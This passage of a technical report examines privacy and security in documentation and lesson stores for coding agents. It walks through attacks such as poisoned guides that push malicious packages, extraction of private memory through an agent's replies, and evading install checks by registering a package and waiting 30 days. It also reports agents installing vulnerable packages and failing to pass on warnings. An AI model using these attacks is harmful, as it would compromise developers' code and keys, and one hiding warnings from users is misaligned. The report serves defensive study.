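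Context7 receives much more, because both of its tools send the user's question to Upstash along with the library's name or identifier. The agent writes the question and may include details from the task that the user never meant to share. Context7 must also keep some record of requests, since Noma's researcher was able to raise his library's ranking by repeating his requests. A count of requests per library would be enough for that, so the ranking change doesn't show that Upstash stores the questions or links them to users.

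| Service | Query | Feedback or lesson | Identity | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context Hub | Search stays local; downloads are visible to the delivery network | Ratings go to maintainers; annotations stay local | Machine identifier | Feedback is on unless the user disables it |
| Context7 | Library and question go to Upstash | The two documentation tools collect none | At least a network address | User installs the service |
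| cq, local store | Stays local | Stays local | None needed | User chooses to connect to a server |
| cq exchange | Goes to Mozilla.ai | Lessons go to the user's private store | GitHub or Google account | User signs in and connects; uploads are then automatic |
| Stack Overflow for Agents | Searches go to the service | Posts and verification reports are for other users to read | Stack Overflow account and an agent profile | User claims the agent; a skill tells it to ask before posting |

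Installing a service is only weak consent to each later disclosure. A user who connects cq to a remote server may not expect it to upload lessons that the agent saved weeks earlier. On Stack Overflow for Agents, a user may approve a post to help other programmers without considering that AI companies could train models on it.

### Context Hub's feedback setting

In *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work*, Ng gives "feedback: false" as the opt-out setting, which makes sense only if feedback is on by default in Context Hub. Chub, a rewrite of Context Hub maintained by a different developer, indirectly supports this reading. According to its README, Chub has the same configuration defaults as the original, and a later version of its code, hosted by Docs.rs, sets both feedback and a separate telemetry option to true.

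Feedback is on by default in Context Hub, so an agent may send it without asking for separate permission. Context Hub does not report every document it delivers, because the agent still has to run the feedback command, or call the corresponding tool if it uses the MCP server. The user might never learn that the agent sent feedback unless the harness asks for approval or the user reads the log.

The rewrite's code shows that Chub 0.1.7 sends each rating with the document's identifier and, optionally, the document's language and version and the file concerned. It also sends the coding agent's name and version, the model if known, and an identifier for the machine. The agent can choose from ten fixed labels, such as "outdated" or "wrong-examples", and can also write a free-text comment. A label reveals little beyond the choice of document, but a comment could contain the clinic's whole error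 report.

Context Hub's README, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, mentions ratings and labels but no comments. Its list of commands describes ratings as going to maintainers, but other passages describe them as going to the documents' authors. Anyone can contribute a document, so an author may be a stranger. That stranger could learn a good deal about users from individual ratings with comments, but little from totals.

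In the rewrite, disabling telemetry doesn't stop feedback from being sent, because the function that sends it checks only the feedback setting. The function also ignores DO_NOT_TRACK, a setting that some developers use to turn off data collection in many programs at once. GitHub (2026) also collects usage data from its command-line tool unless users opt out, but they can do so with DO_NOT_TRACK, and the tool has a mode that shows the data a command would send. GitHub warns that this mode shows only what that exact command would send under the circumstances of that run.

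The rewrite's developer later changed where the data goes. A comment in a newer version of Chub's *telemetry.rs* describes online forwarding as opt-in, with no remote address unless someone sets one. Feedback can therefore be on without being sent to a remote server, so a user has to check both the feedback setting and the destination.

### An identifier that users can't easily change

One of the unreviewed pull requests that LAP found would have replaced Context Hub's hardware-derived client identifier. Chub, the rewrite, gives an idea of how such an identifier works. It takes an ID that the operating system assigns to the machine and runs it through SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a fixed-length value from which nobody can practically recover the original ID.

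The hash hides the original ID, but the operator can still tell when two reports came from the same machine. The hash stays the same even if the user deletes and reinstalls the program. If another program hashes the same ID in the same way, it gets the same value, and the two operators could combine their records about that machine. *machine-id*, a manual page for systemd, the software that manages many Linux systems, therefore recommends hashing the ID with a key specific to each application. The rewrite's README doesn't mention such a key.

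"Hardware-derived" may also be slightly wrong on Linux. According to Debian's *machine-id*, a Linux machine's ID is usually generated randomly during installation and stays the same after restarts and hardware replacements. If Context Hub uses that ID, replacing hardware won't give the user a new identity.

A random identifier for each installation would be less intrusive. According to Claude-mem's *Telemetry*, the memory tool uses one, although its data collection is also on by default. The operator can still connect reports from the same installation, but can't use the identifier to match them with another program's data.

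A permanent identifier takes away some of users' privacy. The best argument for it is that it helps the maintainers count each machine's vote only once. This works against accidental repetition but not against an attacker, because in the rewrite the program supplies the identifier with each report, and an attacker can easily supply a different one each time.

### What a private namespace protects

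A private namespace is a section of a store that only certain users can read. *cq exchange* gives each user one. The user signs in with GitHub or Google and creates time-limited keys for their agents, so a stolen key eventually stops working. The namespace would keep the clinic's error report from other users and their agents, but not from Mozilla.ai. The website displays lessons for the user to review, so the service presumably stores them in readable form.

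A company can keep the text away from outside operators by running its own cq server, or by adding a private folder of documents to Context Hub. freeCodeCamp's *How to Use Context Hub (chub) to Build a Companion Relevance Engine* shows how to search such a folder together with the public collection. The agent reads the private documents from disk, but a rating could still reveal that they exist. The rewrite's feedback function sends a document's identifier without checking whether the document is public. Unless another part of the program checks this first, voting down a private guide called harbour-clinic/refunds would send that name to the operator.

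Chub also has a design for sharing annotations within a team by saving them in the project's Git repository. These annotations are as private as the repository. If the team later makes the repository public, it also publishes the annotations, including deleted ones that remain in the Git history.

Moving a lesson from a private store to a public one exposes its contents to more people. In cq's format, these could include the lesson's summary, explanation and recommended action, along with its subject tags, programming languages, frameworks, dates and any creator's name. Even if the reviewer rewrites the text, an unusual combination of tags could point to the author. For users outside Mozilla.ai, moving lessons from private to public stores is still only planned.

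Wilson's idea of merging several companies' lessons would help, because a general rule drawn from three companies' reports doesn't clearly identify any of them. It offers less protection for rare problems, because if only one company has reported a fault, there is no other lesson to merge with its own. Publishing the number of contributing organisations would then confirm that the lesson came from a single source.

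### Getting an agent to repeat what it remembers

An attacker without access to the store may be able to read private lessons by asking an agent that has access. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested this on agents that save users' past requests and retrieve similar ones as examples for new tasks. The retrieved requests enter the model's context as text, so an ordinary user of the same agent can try to make the model repeat them.

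Researchers tested an attack that extracts stored requests from an agent's memory. They used two agents, one that answered questions about medical records and one that shopped online, each with 200 stored requests. With 30 prompts, the attack recovered 50 requests from the medical agent and 26 from the shopping agent. The attacker only needed to send requests and read the answers, without direct access to the memory.

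The experiment didn't cover cq, Context Hub or any other store of coding lessons. In a public store the attack would be pointless, since anyone can search the lessons directly. It would also gain little on a personal machine where only the owner of the notes gives the agent requests. The closest match to the experiment is a company agent that answers outsiders and can also read the company's private lessons. For example, an agent that sorts public bug reports might search a team's cq server for a known fix. Someone who files a report could ask the agent to reply with the lessons it finds.

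The server requires an access key, but this doesn't stop the attack because the agent already has the key. Giving agents that deal with the public a separate store would prevent an attacker from retrieving the team's other lessons through them. The recovery rates from the medical and shopping agents are a poor guide to how often such an attack would work, because coding agents use different instructions and models, and the company may check replies before publishing them.

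### Removing detail makes a lesson harder to check

The safest version of the clinic's lesson would be that code handling Stripe notices must keep the raw message. This identifies nobody, but it leaves out which library versions the lesson applies to, what the original code did wrong, and whether the agent tested this fix on its own. The full report would include some of these details.

In the study by Lee and colleagues, bad lessons caused half as many failures when agents could also open the original runs. Those runs are also the material most likely to contain file paths, customer data and keys.

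Sometimes the private detail is the most important part of the lesson. In the earlier certificate example, a reviewer might well remove the fact that the company's network equipment decrypts traffic, because it concerns the company's security. That would leave only advice to turn off certificate checks, with nothing to lead a careful reader to the safe fix.

The author can often avoid the conflict by reproducing the fault in a small new project with invented data. For the Stripe problem, this could be a few lines of code, a made-up notice and a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. Other agents can run the test without learning anything about the clinic. This takes extra work, and some faults appear only on the company's own network or with its real data. For those, a reviewer could examine the original evidence and publish only the lesson, but readers would have to trust the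 reviewer.

Removing identities causes a similar problem, because a store can't tell five independent confirmations from five by the same user without some information about who sent them. One compromise is to extend systemd's advice and derive a different identifier for each lesson from a secret on the user's machine. The store could then detect that a machine had confirmed the same lesson twice, but it couldn't list everything that machine had confirmed. It also couldn't build up a reputation for a contributor or look for their other false reports after finding one. An attacker could still invent new secrets, so the store would need some other limit on fake identities.

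## Checks before content is published, read and acted on

A service can check a document before publishing it. Software on the user's machine can check it again when it arrives and before the agent acts on it. If something still goes wrong, the service can withdraw the document. Different failures are best handled at different points, so a good filter may achieve little if it runs at the wrong one.

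In *MCP-DPT* (2026), Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues divided systems that use the Model Context Protocol into six layers, from the company that trains the model to the registry that lists servers. For each attack, they chose one layer that should stop it first and another that should contain it if the first fails. They also mapped existing defences onto the layers and found that most protect individual tools, with much less protection for the application that runs the model, the network connection and the supply chain.

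### Review and proof of ownership

Human review is the broadest check before publication, because someone who knows the software can spot wrong advice, an unnecessary package or a hidden command, but it also takes the most time. Bagmar and Saraf report that projects often merge documentation-only changes automatically and that reviewers see extra package servers as normal. They cite an attack on the Ultralytics project, whose package was downloaded 8.9 million times a month. The attacker used a proposed change labelled as documentation to make the project's automation release versions containing a cryptocurrency miner.

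To save time, reviewers could concentrate on the lines that can do the most damage, comparing every package name, server address and command with the library owner's documentation. This would catch most of the attacks described in earlier sections, but not the advice to turn off certificate checks, which involves no package or server.

A service can also check that a document comes from the software's owner by asking the contributor to do something only the owner can do, such as put a given code on the company's website. Context Hub could then reserve the folder named stripe for Stripe. This stops strangers from posing as Stripe, but it doesn't help if someone steals Stripe's account, or if the owner of a new library is the attacker, as in the Context7 case. The service would also need a separate, clearly labelled place for useful documents by other people.

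### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets readers check a document's origin without trusting the server that delivered it. The author's software computes a hash of the document and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the private key's holder signed the document and that the text hasn't changed since.

Software publishers used to guard signing keys for years. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains how Sigstore, a system for signing software, avoids this. The publisher signs in with an existing identity, such as a GitHub account, and gets a certificate that soon expires. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. SLSA, a related standard, records which source code and build process produced a program. Neither Sigstore nor SLSA shows which registry delivered the copy a user installed.

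A signature can't show that a text is true. If Shmueli had signed his false Stripe guide, a check would have confirmed that he wrote it and that nobody had changed it. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a system for signing agents' output and says that the system's checks establish origin and integrity but not safety.

The same problem arises when an agent reports on its own work. *PCM* (2026), which describes a protocol for messages between agents, notes that an agent with its own key can label its results however it likes. If an agent signs a lesson that says "tests passed", readers know only that the agent made this claim. A signature from a separate program that ran the tests is stronger evidence that they passed.

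Signatures are still useful because they let readers rely on authors they already trust. After an attack, the service can also look for everything else the same person signed.

### Filters

A service can automatically scan new documents for commands, unfamiliar servers and packages that don't exist. A lookup on PyPI takes almost no effort and would have flagged both of Shmueli's guides, but it wouldn't flag a package that the attacker had already registered.

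Filters for commands, by contrast, can also flag most harmless setup guides, Kao and colleagues found. A more useful filter might report only what a revision adds, such as a package that the owner's documentation never mentions, and leave the decision to a person.

Filters on submissions also miss content that agents write themselves. *EVOMAL* (2026) studied coding agents that write and save their own skills, including malicious ones. It tested a filter for suspicious code patterns, a limit based on how similar skills were, and a list of trusted signers. All three failed, each for a different reason. The paper concludes that when an agent writes a malicious skill, the defence has to act on the agent.

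Compiling documents from official specifications, as LAP does, avoids strangers' text altogether but loses any advice that the specifications leave out.

### Accepting a contributor's knowledge but not the text

Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*, propose a way to use outside contributions without merging outside code. The contributor's code only serves as evidence, and the project's own agent writes the version that the project may merge. There are seven steps:

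1. The contributor develops and tests a change with a local agent.
2. An agent condenses the code, tests and record of the session into a set of claims about what the change should do and why.
3. Another agent presents these claims in a form the reviewers prefer, such as a test plan or a list of risks.
4. The contributor corrects the claims, removes private material and takes responsibility for what remains.
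5. The project's reviewers decide whether they want the change.
6. The project's agent writes new code under the project's own rules.
7. The reviewers check and test this code as usual.

Each claim links to its evidence, so a reviewer can check a doubtful one without reading the whole session. The system marks all outside material as untrusted. By default, the project's agent sees only the claims, the links and the reviewers' conditions, which leaves fewer ways for hidden instructions to reach it.

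The same method could work for documentation. A contributor to Context Hub could submit the claim that Stripe's signature check needs the raw message, with a test that demonstrates it, and the project's agent would write the passage. This would remove many commands hidden in the contributor's text, but reviewers could still believe a false claim. If they accepted that Stripe Checkout needs an extra package, for example, the project's agent would write the command to install it.

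Zhang and Sun have tested only part of the method, on seven small pull requests that projects had already merged. They graded the results themselves, and no project maintainers took part. All seven sets of claims linked to evidence, while none of the ordinary summaries did. Zhang and Sun also added imitation malicious code to each pull request, and it was rejected in all seven sets of claims. However, the test software had already marked this code as illegitimate, so the result shows only that the format can include a warning.

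The extra steps take time, and Zhang and Sun don't claim that the method saves time overall. They consider it too much work for small fixes, which probably include most corrections to documentation. The method would make more sense for a new setup guide that tells agents to install software.

### When an agent retrieves a document

A user can tell the agent to keep using the version of a document that someone has reviewed. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that does this for agents' instructions. It stores a hash of each file, recomputes it during installation, and stops if the two differ. A lockfile in each project lists what the system installed and where it came from.

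This stops anyone from quietly replacing a document after the review. It doesn't help if the reviewed version was already bad, or if the document tells the agent to fetch more text from elsewhere, as Moltbook's skill did. The user also has to approve corrections before the agent sees them. The system can detect accidental changes to the lockfile, but malicious software running under the user's account could forge the lockfile's stamp.

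Agents should also see where a document came from, when it last changed and whether it is still valid. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* that applications normally give the model only the text of a stored record, without its date or status. If two records conflict, the model can't tell which is out of date. Adding this information takes little space in the context, but it helps only if the service has verified it.

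A lesson can carry an expiry date or a mark showing that its owner has withdrawn it, but these only help if the software that retrieves lessons acts on them. Shen and colleagues tested this with five memory systems for agents. They stored an old policy, such as one that let a single reviewer approve a software release, along with a newer policy that forbade this. Nine models then decided what to do based on what each system returned.

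None of the five systems enforced policy withdrawals in every case. Some failed to record that the old policy was no longer valid, and one recorded it but didn't show this to the application. Graphiti and mem0 returned both the old and new policies, though mem0 did so only after the researchers changed a setting. Both systems ranked the old policy first in every scenario, and agents took the forbidden action in more than 40% of trials.

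The remedy is to remove invalid records before the model sees them. Shen and colleagues built a program that does this when a record's status is visible or when two records clearly contradict each other. Checking who wrote the record wouldn't have helped, because the old policy did come from the organisation.

Expiry dates may suit programming lessons less well, since the findings that Monperrus rechecked seemed to become wrong after specific updates rather than with age. A store could instead require a new test whenever the relevant library has a new release.

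A harness can also label retrieved text as outside advice that doesn't have the user's authority. Some indirect evidence suggests this could help, because the agents in Bagmar and Saraf's tests distrusted an error message more than the project's own files. However, the tests didn't include such a label, and other agents have followed error messages. A label also gives the model no reason to doubt a false statement about a library.

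### Scoring documents for signs of poisoning

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, tested a program that checks retrieved documents and gives each answer a trust score. The score is

*T* = 0.4*F* + 0.35*C* + 0.25(1 − *P*).

*F* measures how well the documents support the model's answer, *C* how well they agree with each other, and *P* how likely it is that someone has poisoned them. To estimate *P*, the program looks for suspicious phrases, odd formatting, contradictions and documents that differ from the rest. It raises an alarm if *T* falls below 0.5.

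This formula alone can miss obvious poisoning, because *P* can lower the score by at most 0.25. The program therefore reduces the score further when *P* exceeds 0.7. For example, a score of 0.59 with *P* = 0.9 falls to 0.43, which raises the alarm.

In one test, the program checked 40 rules for writing secure code, such as how to store passwords. Giri and colleagues altered 12 of them (30%) in several ways. The published rates work out to the following counts.

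| Change to the rule | Altered rules caught, of 12 | False alarms, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Added a false "correction" with an unsafe instruction | 12 | 2 |
| Replaced a name or value | 7 | 17 |
| Added a contradicting statement | 0 | 0 |
| Added words that weaken the advice | 0 | 0 |
| A mixture of these | 1 | 0 |

The program was good at finding added instructions but missed changes that weakened or contradicted the advice. A false package name would be closest to the second row, where most alarms were false. A new guide might be even harder to catch if the collection holds nothing to compare it with.

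These rates are very uncertain because each test used only 12 altered rules. The true rate could be as low as about 76% for the perfect result in the first row, and as high as about 24% for a result of zero. The program may also do slightly better than these rates, because Giri and colleagues counted a miss even when the search had not returned the altered rule. They measured only whether the program raised an alarm, not how often a model would have followed the bad advice.

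The score also depends on the model and the subject. On a set of general factual claims, the program was right 73% of the time, less than the 85% it would have scored by treating every document as safe. Each check took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor, which is too slow to run at every step an agent takes but acceptable for checking a collection before publication.

### Instructions and automatic checks before installation

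Bagmar and Saraf tested whether telling an agent to be careful would stop it from installing unsafe software. They gave three GPT models in Codex CLI increasingly specific instructions. Each result below comes from 15 runs in total.

| Added instruction | Caught a hidden package server | Caught an old version with a known vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
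| Verify package names and sources | 87% | 0% |
| Flag any package server other than PyPI | 93% | 0% |

The instructions helped only with the danger they mentioned. One agent remarked that the version was "quite old" and installed it anyway. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check versions for known vulnerabilities, it caught the old version in all ten runs, compared with two of ten without the instruction. This test used a different model and only one package.

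Instructions cost almost nothing, but the user has to think of every danger in advance. A clever README might also persuade the agent to make an exception. Bagmar and Saraf therefore wrote a program of about 400 lines that checks each install command in Claude Code before it runs. The program blocks the command if it finds any of these problems:

- The name closely resembles that of a popular package.
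- The package doesn't exist on PyPI.
- The package first appeared less than 30 days ago.
- The command uses an unknown package server.
- A requirements file contains a hidden server.
- The command changes the installer's settings file.
- The requested version has a known vulnerability and a fixed version exists.

The program caught ten of the eleven attacks it was meant to stop. It missed only the misleading error message, which every model had caught. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code also caught ten, missing only the vulnerable version, so the two together would have caught all eleven. The program's name and source checks raised false alarms for five of the 1,000 most popular Python packages, because each had a name very similar to another package's.

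These results show that simple checks can cover most of the models' weaknesses, but Bagmar and Saraf tested the program on the attacks they had designed it for. The program also checks only commands that use the pip installer, and an attacker who knows the rules can get past it by registering a harmless-looking name and waiting 30 days.

A warning that comes after installation may also never reach the user. The npm installer prints a list of known vulnerabilities after it finishes. In 20 tests with vulnerable packages, GPT-5.5 passed this warning on to the user only once.

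*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) uses a similar check to stop agents from choosing outdated packages. It looks up every package that an agent adds to a project's dependency list. If the package doesn't exist, or the entry rules out the latest release, YUL blocks the change and tells the agent what to fix. Without YUL, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. With YUL, the agents first chose an outdated version in 96 runs and switched to the latest release in 91 of them.

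The latest release of a package isn't always the safest. If an attacker takes over a real package and publishes a malicious version, YUL could push agents towards it. Some update tools wait several days before adopting a release, which gives people time to discover an attack but also delays security fixes.

### Approval, sandboxes and network limits

A harness can ask the user to approve each command. This lets the user stop an obviously dangerous one, but a command to install everything in requirements.txt looks the same whether or not the file contains an attacker's server. Bagmar and Saraf recommend that the harness open the file and show any unusual servers before asking for approval. Users who see dozens of harmless requests may also stop reading them. Many users turn on automatic approval, which removes the check.

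A sandbox limits the damage when a bad command runs. For example, the harness can run commands in a container that holds the project's files but not the user's passwords, browser data or other projects. Malicious software in the container can still read or change the project and any keys the user puts there for testing. It can also leave code in the project that does harm later outside the container.

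Limiting the sandbox's network access makes it harder to send stolen data out. The sandbox might allow connections to PyPI while the agent installs packages, then block all connections while it runs the program. But a program that uses Stripe can't be tested fully without connecting to Stripe, so users have to make exceptions, which attackers can sometimes use. In the Context7 demonstration, the agent sent passwords to a repository the attacker controlled. A list of allowed addresses that included the repository's host wouldn't have blocked this.

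### Lessons that carry their own tests

Even with these checks, some wrong lessons will reach agents. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can retest a lesson when someone disputes it. It is for a team of agents building one program. When an agent discovers something useful, for example that a function returns nothing for an unknown user, it records the finding and the file it concerns. The harness then shows the finding to other agents when they open that file.

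The agent can attach a short test, which the harness runs before sharing the finding. If the test fails, the harness rejects the finding. If the test stops before checking the claim, for example because some software is missing, the harness shares the finding but marks it as unchecked. When another agent disputes a finding that has a test, the harness runs the test again. If the test now fails, agents stop receiving the finding, though a record of it remains.

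In one set of runs, these tests rejected 14% of the findings that agents tried to share. Agents disputed an average of 0.9 findings per task, and the harness withdrew an average of 0.2 per task after rerunning the test. These figures show that the process works in practice, but not how many wrong findings went undisputed.

The tests can check that a function exists, accepts certain inputs or returns a certain type of value, but not whether the advice is wise. A test of the certificate lesson could confirm that turning off certificate checks lets the program connect, and it would pass every time. The lesson's author also chooses the test, so an attacker can write one that always passes or that checks only the true part of the lesson. Even a test written in good faith applies only to the software versions it ran on.

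In a public store, the test would also be code from a stranger, so an attacker could put malicious code in it that would run on every reader's agent that ran the test. Allowing only simple operations, as Xue and colleagues do, isn't enough to prevent this, because importing a malicious package can run its code.

The store's operator should therefore run the test on a temporary machine without passwords, private data or an open network connection. The operator could then sign the result and publish the software versions and output. This costs money, and it won't work for lessons that depend on a private system or a live service. The operator should mark those lessons as untested. Readers who need more certainty can run the test in their own sandbox.

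A test also doesn't reveal hidden instructions in the rest of the lesson. Xue and colleagues' system stopped a compromised agent from sending harmful messages to its teammates, but only because the system doesn't allow free-form messages. They warn that it doesn't protect against instructions in findings or shared code.

### Withdrawing a lesson everywhere

Deleting a bad lesson from the store leaves copies in downloaded documents, agents' notes and project instruction files, as well as other lessons based on it. *Always-On Agents* argues that a withdrawal has to reach all of these, and notes that research on shared memory rarely tests whether this happens.

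A store can publish a list of withdrawn lessons, with the reason for each withdrawal, to warn users without recording who retrieved each lesson. The user's software could download the whole list and compare it with the project's lockfile, so the store wouldn't learn which lessons the user had.

This works only if copies keep the original lesson's identifier. An agent that writes a new lesson based on an old one should record which one it used, and an agent that changes code because of a lesson should note this in the project's history.

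*Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that a standard list of a program's components lets a company find every program that contains a bad package. But the list doesn't show which agent session added the package or whether anyone reviewed it. It also wouldn't help the company find programs in which an agent had turned off certificate checks, because that is a setting, not a component.

### One false recommendation from publication to withdrawal

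An attacker could register a harmless package called stripe-checkout-guard on PyPI, wait 40 days, and then submit a Stripe guide to Context Hub that lists the package as required. If Context Hub published the guide, the attacker could then add malicious code to the package.

**Before publication.** A check for nonexistent package names would not flag the guide, because the package exists, and a malware scan would find only harmless code. A signature would confirm only that the attacker wrote the guide. A reviewer could stop the attack by noticing that Stripe's own documentation never mentions the package. Requiring proof of ownership would also keep the guide out of the folder reserved for Stripe.

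**On retrieval.** If the guide is published, pinning its version only ensures that the agent reads the same false guide each time. An expiry date may not remove it for months. A program like the one by Giri and colleagues would probably flag little in it, since the guide contains no strange phrases and may not contradict anything in the collection. A label showing that an unknown contributor wrote the guide gives the agent its best reason to look for the package in Stripe's documentation.

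**Before action.** The check by Bagmar and Saraf would let the package through, because it is on PyPI, is more than 30 days old and has a name that doesn't closely resemble a popular package's. YUL would accept its latest release. A strong model might still refuse to use it, as Opus did with Shmueli's packages, though those didn't exist on PyPI. If the agent installs the package in a sandbox without real keys or an open network connection, the malicious code can't steal much until the developer runs the finished program with real keys.

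A test that opens a payment page would pass, because the package doesn't interfere with payments. To discover the attack, someone has to notice the theft or inspect the package. PyPI can then remove the package and Context Hub can withdraw the guide, but copies on users' machines may remain for a day or longer. Developers still have to find the package in their projects, delete it from their dependency lists and CLAUDE.md files, and replace every key that the program could read.
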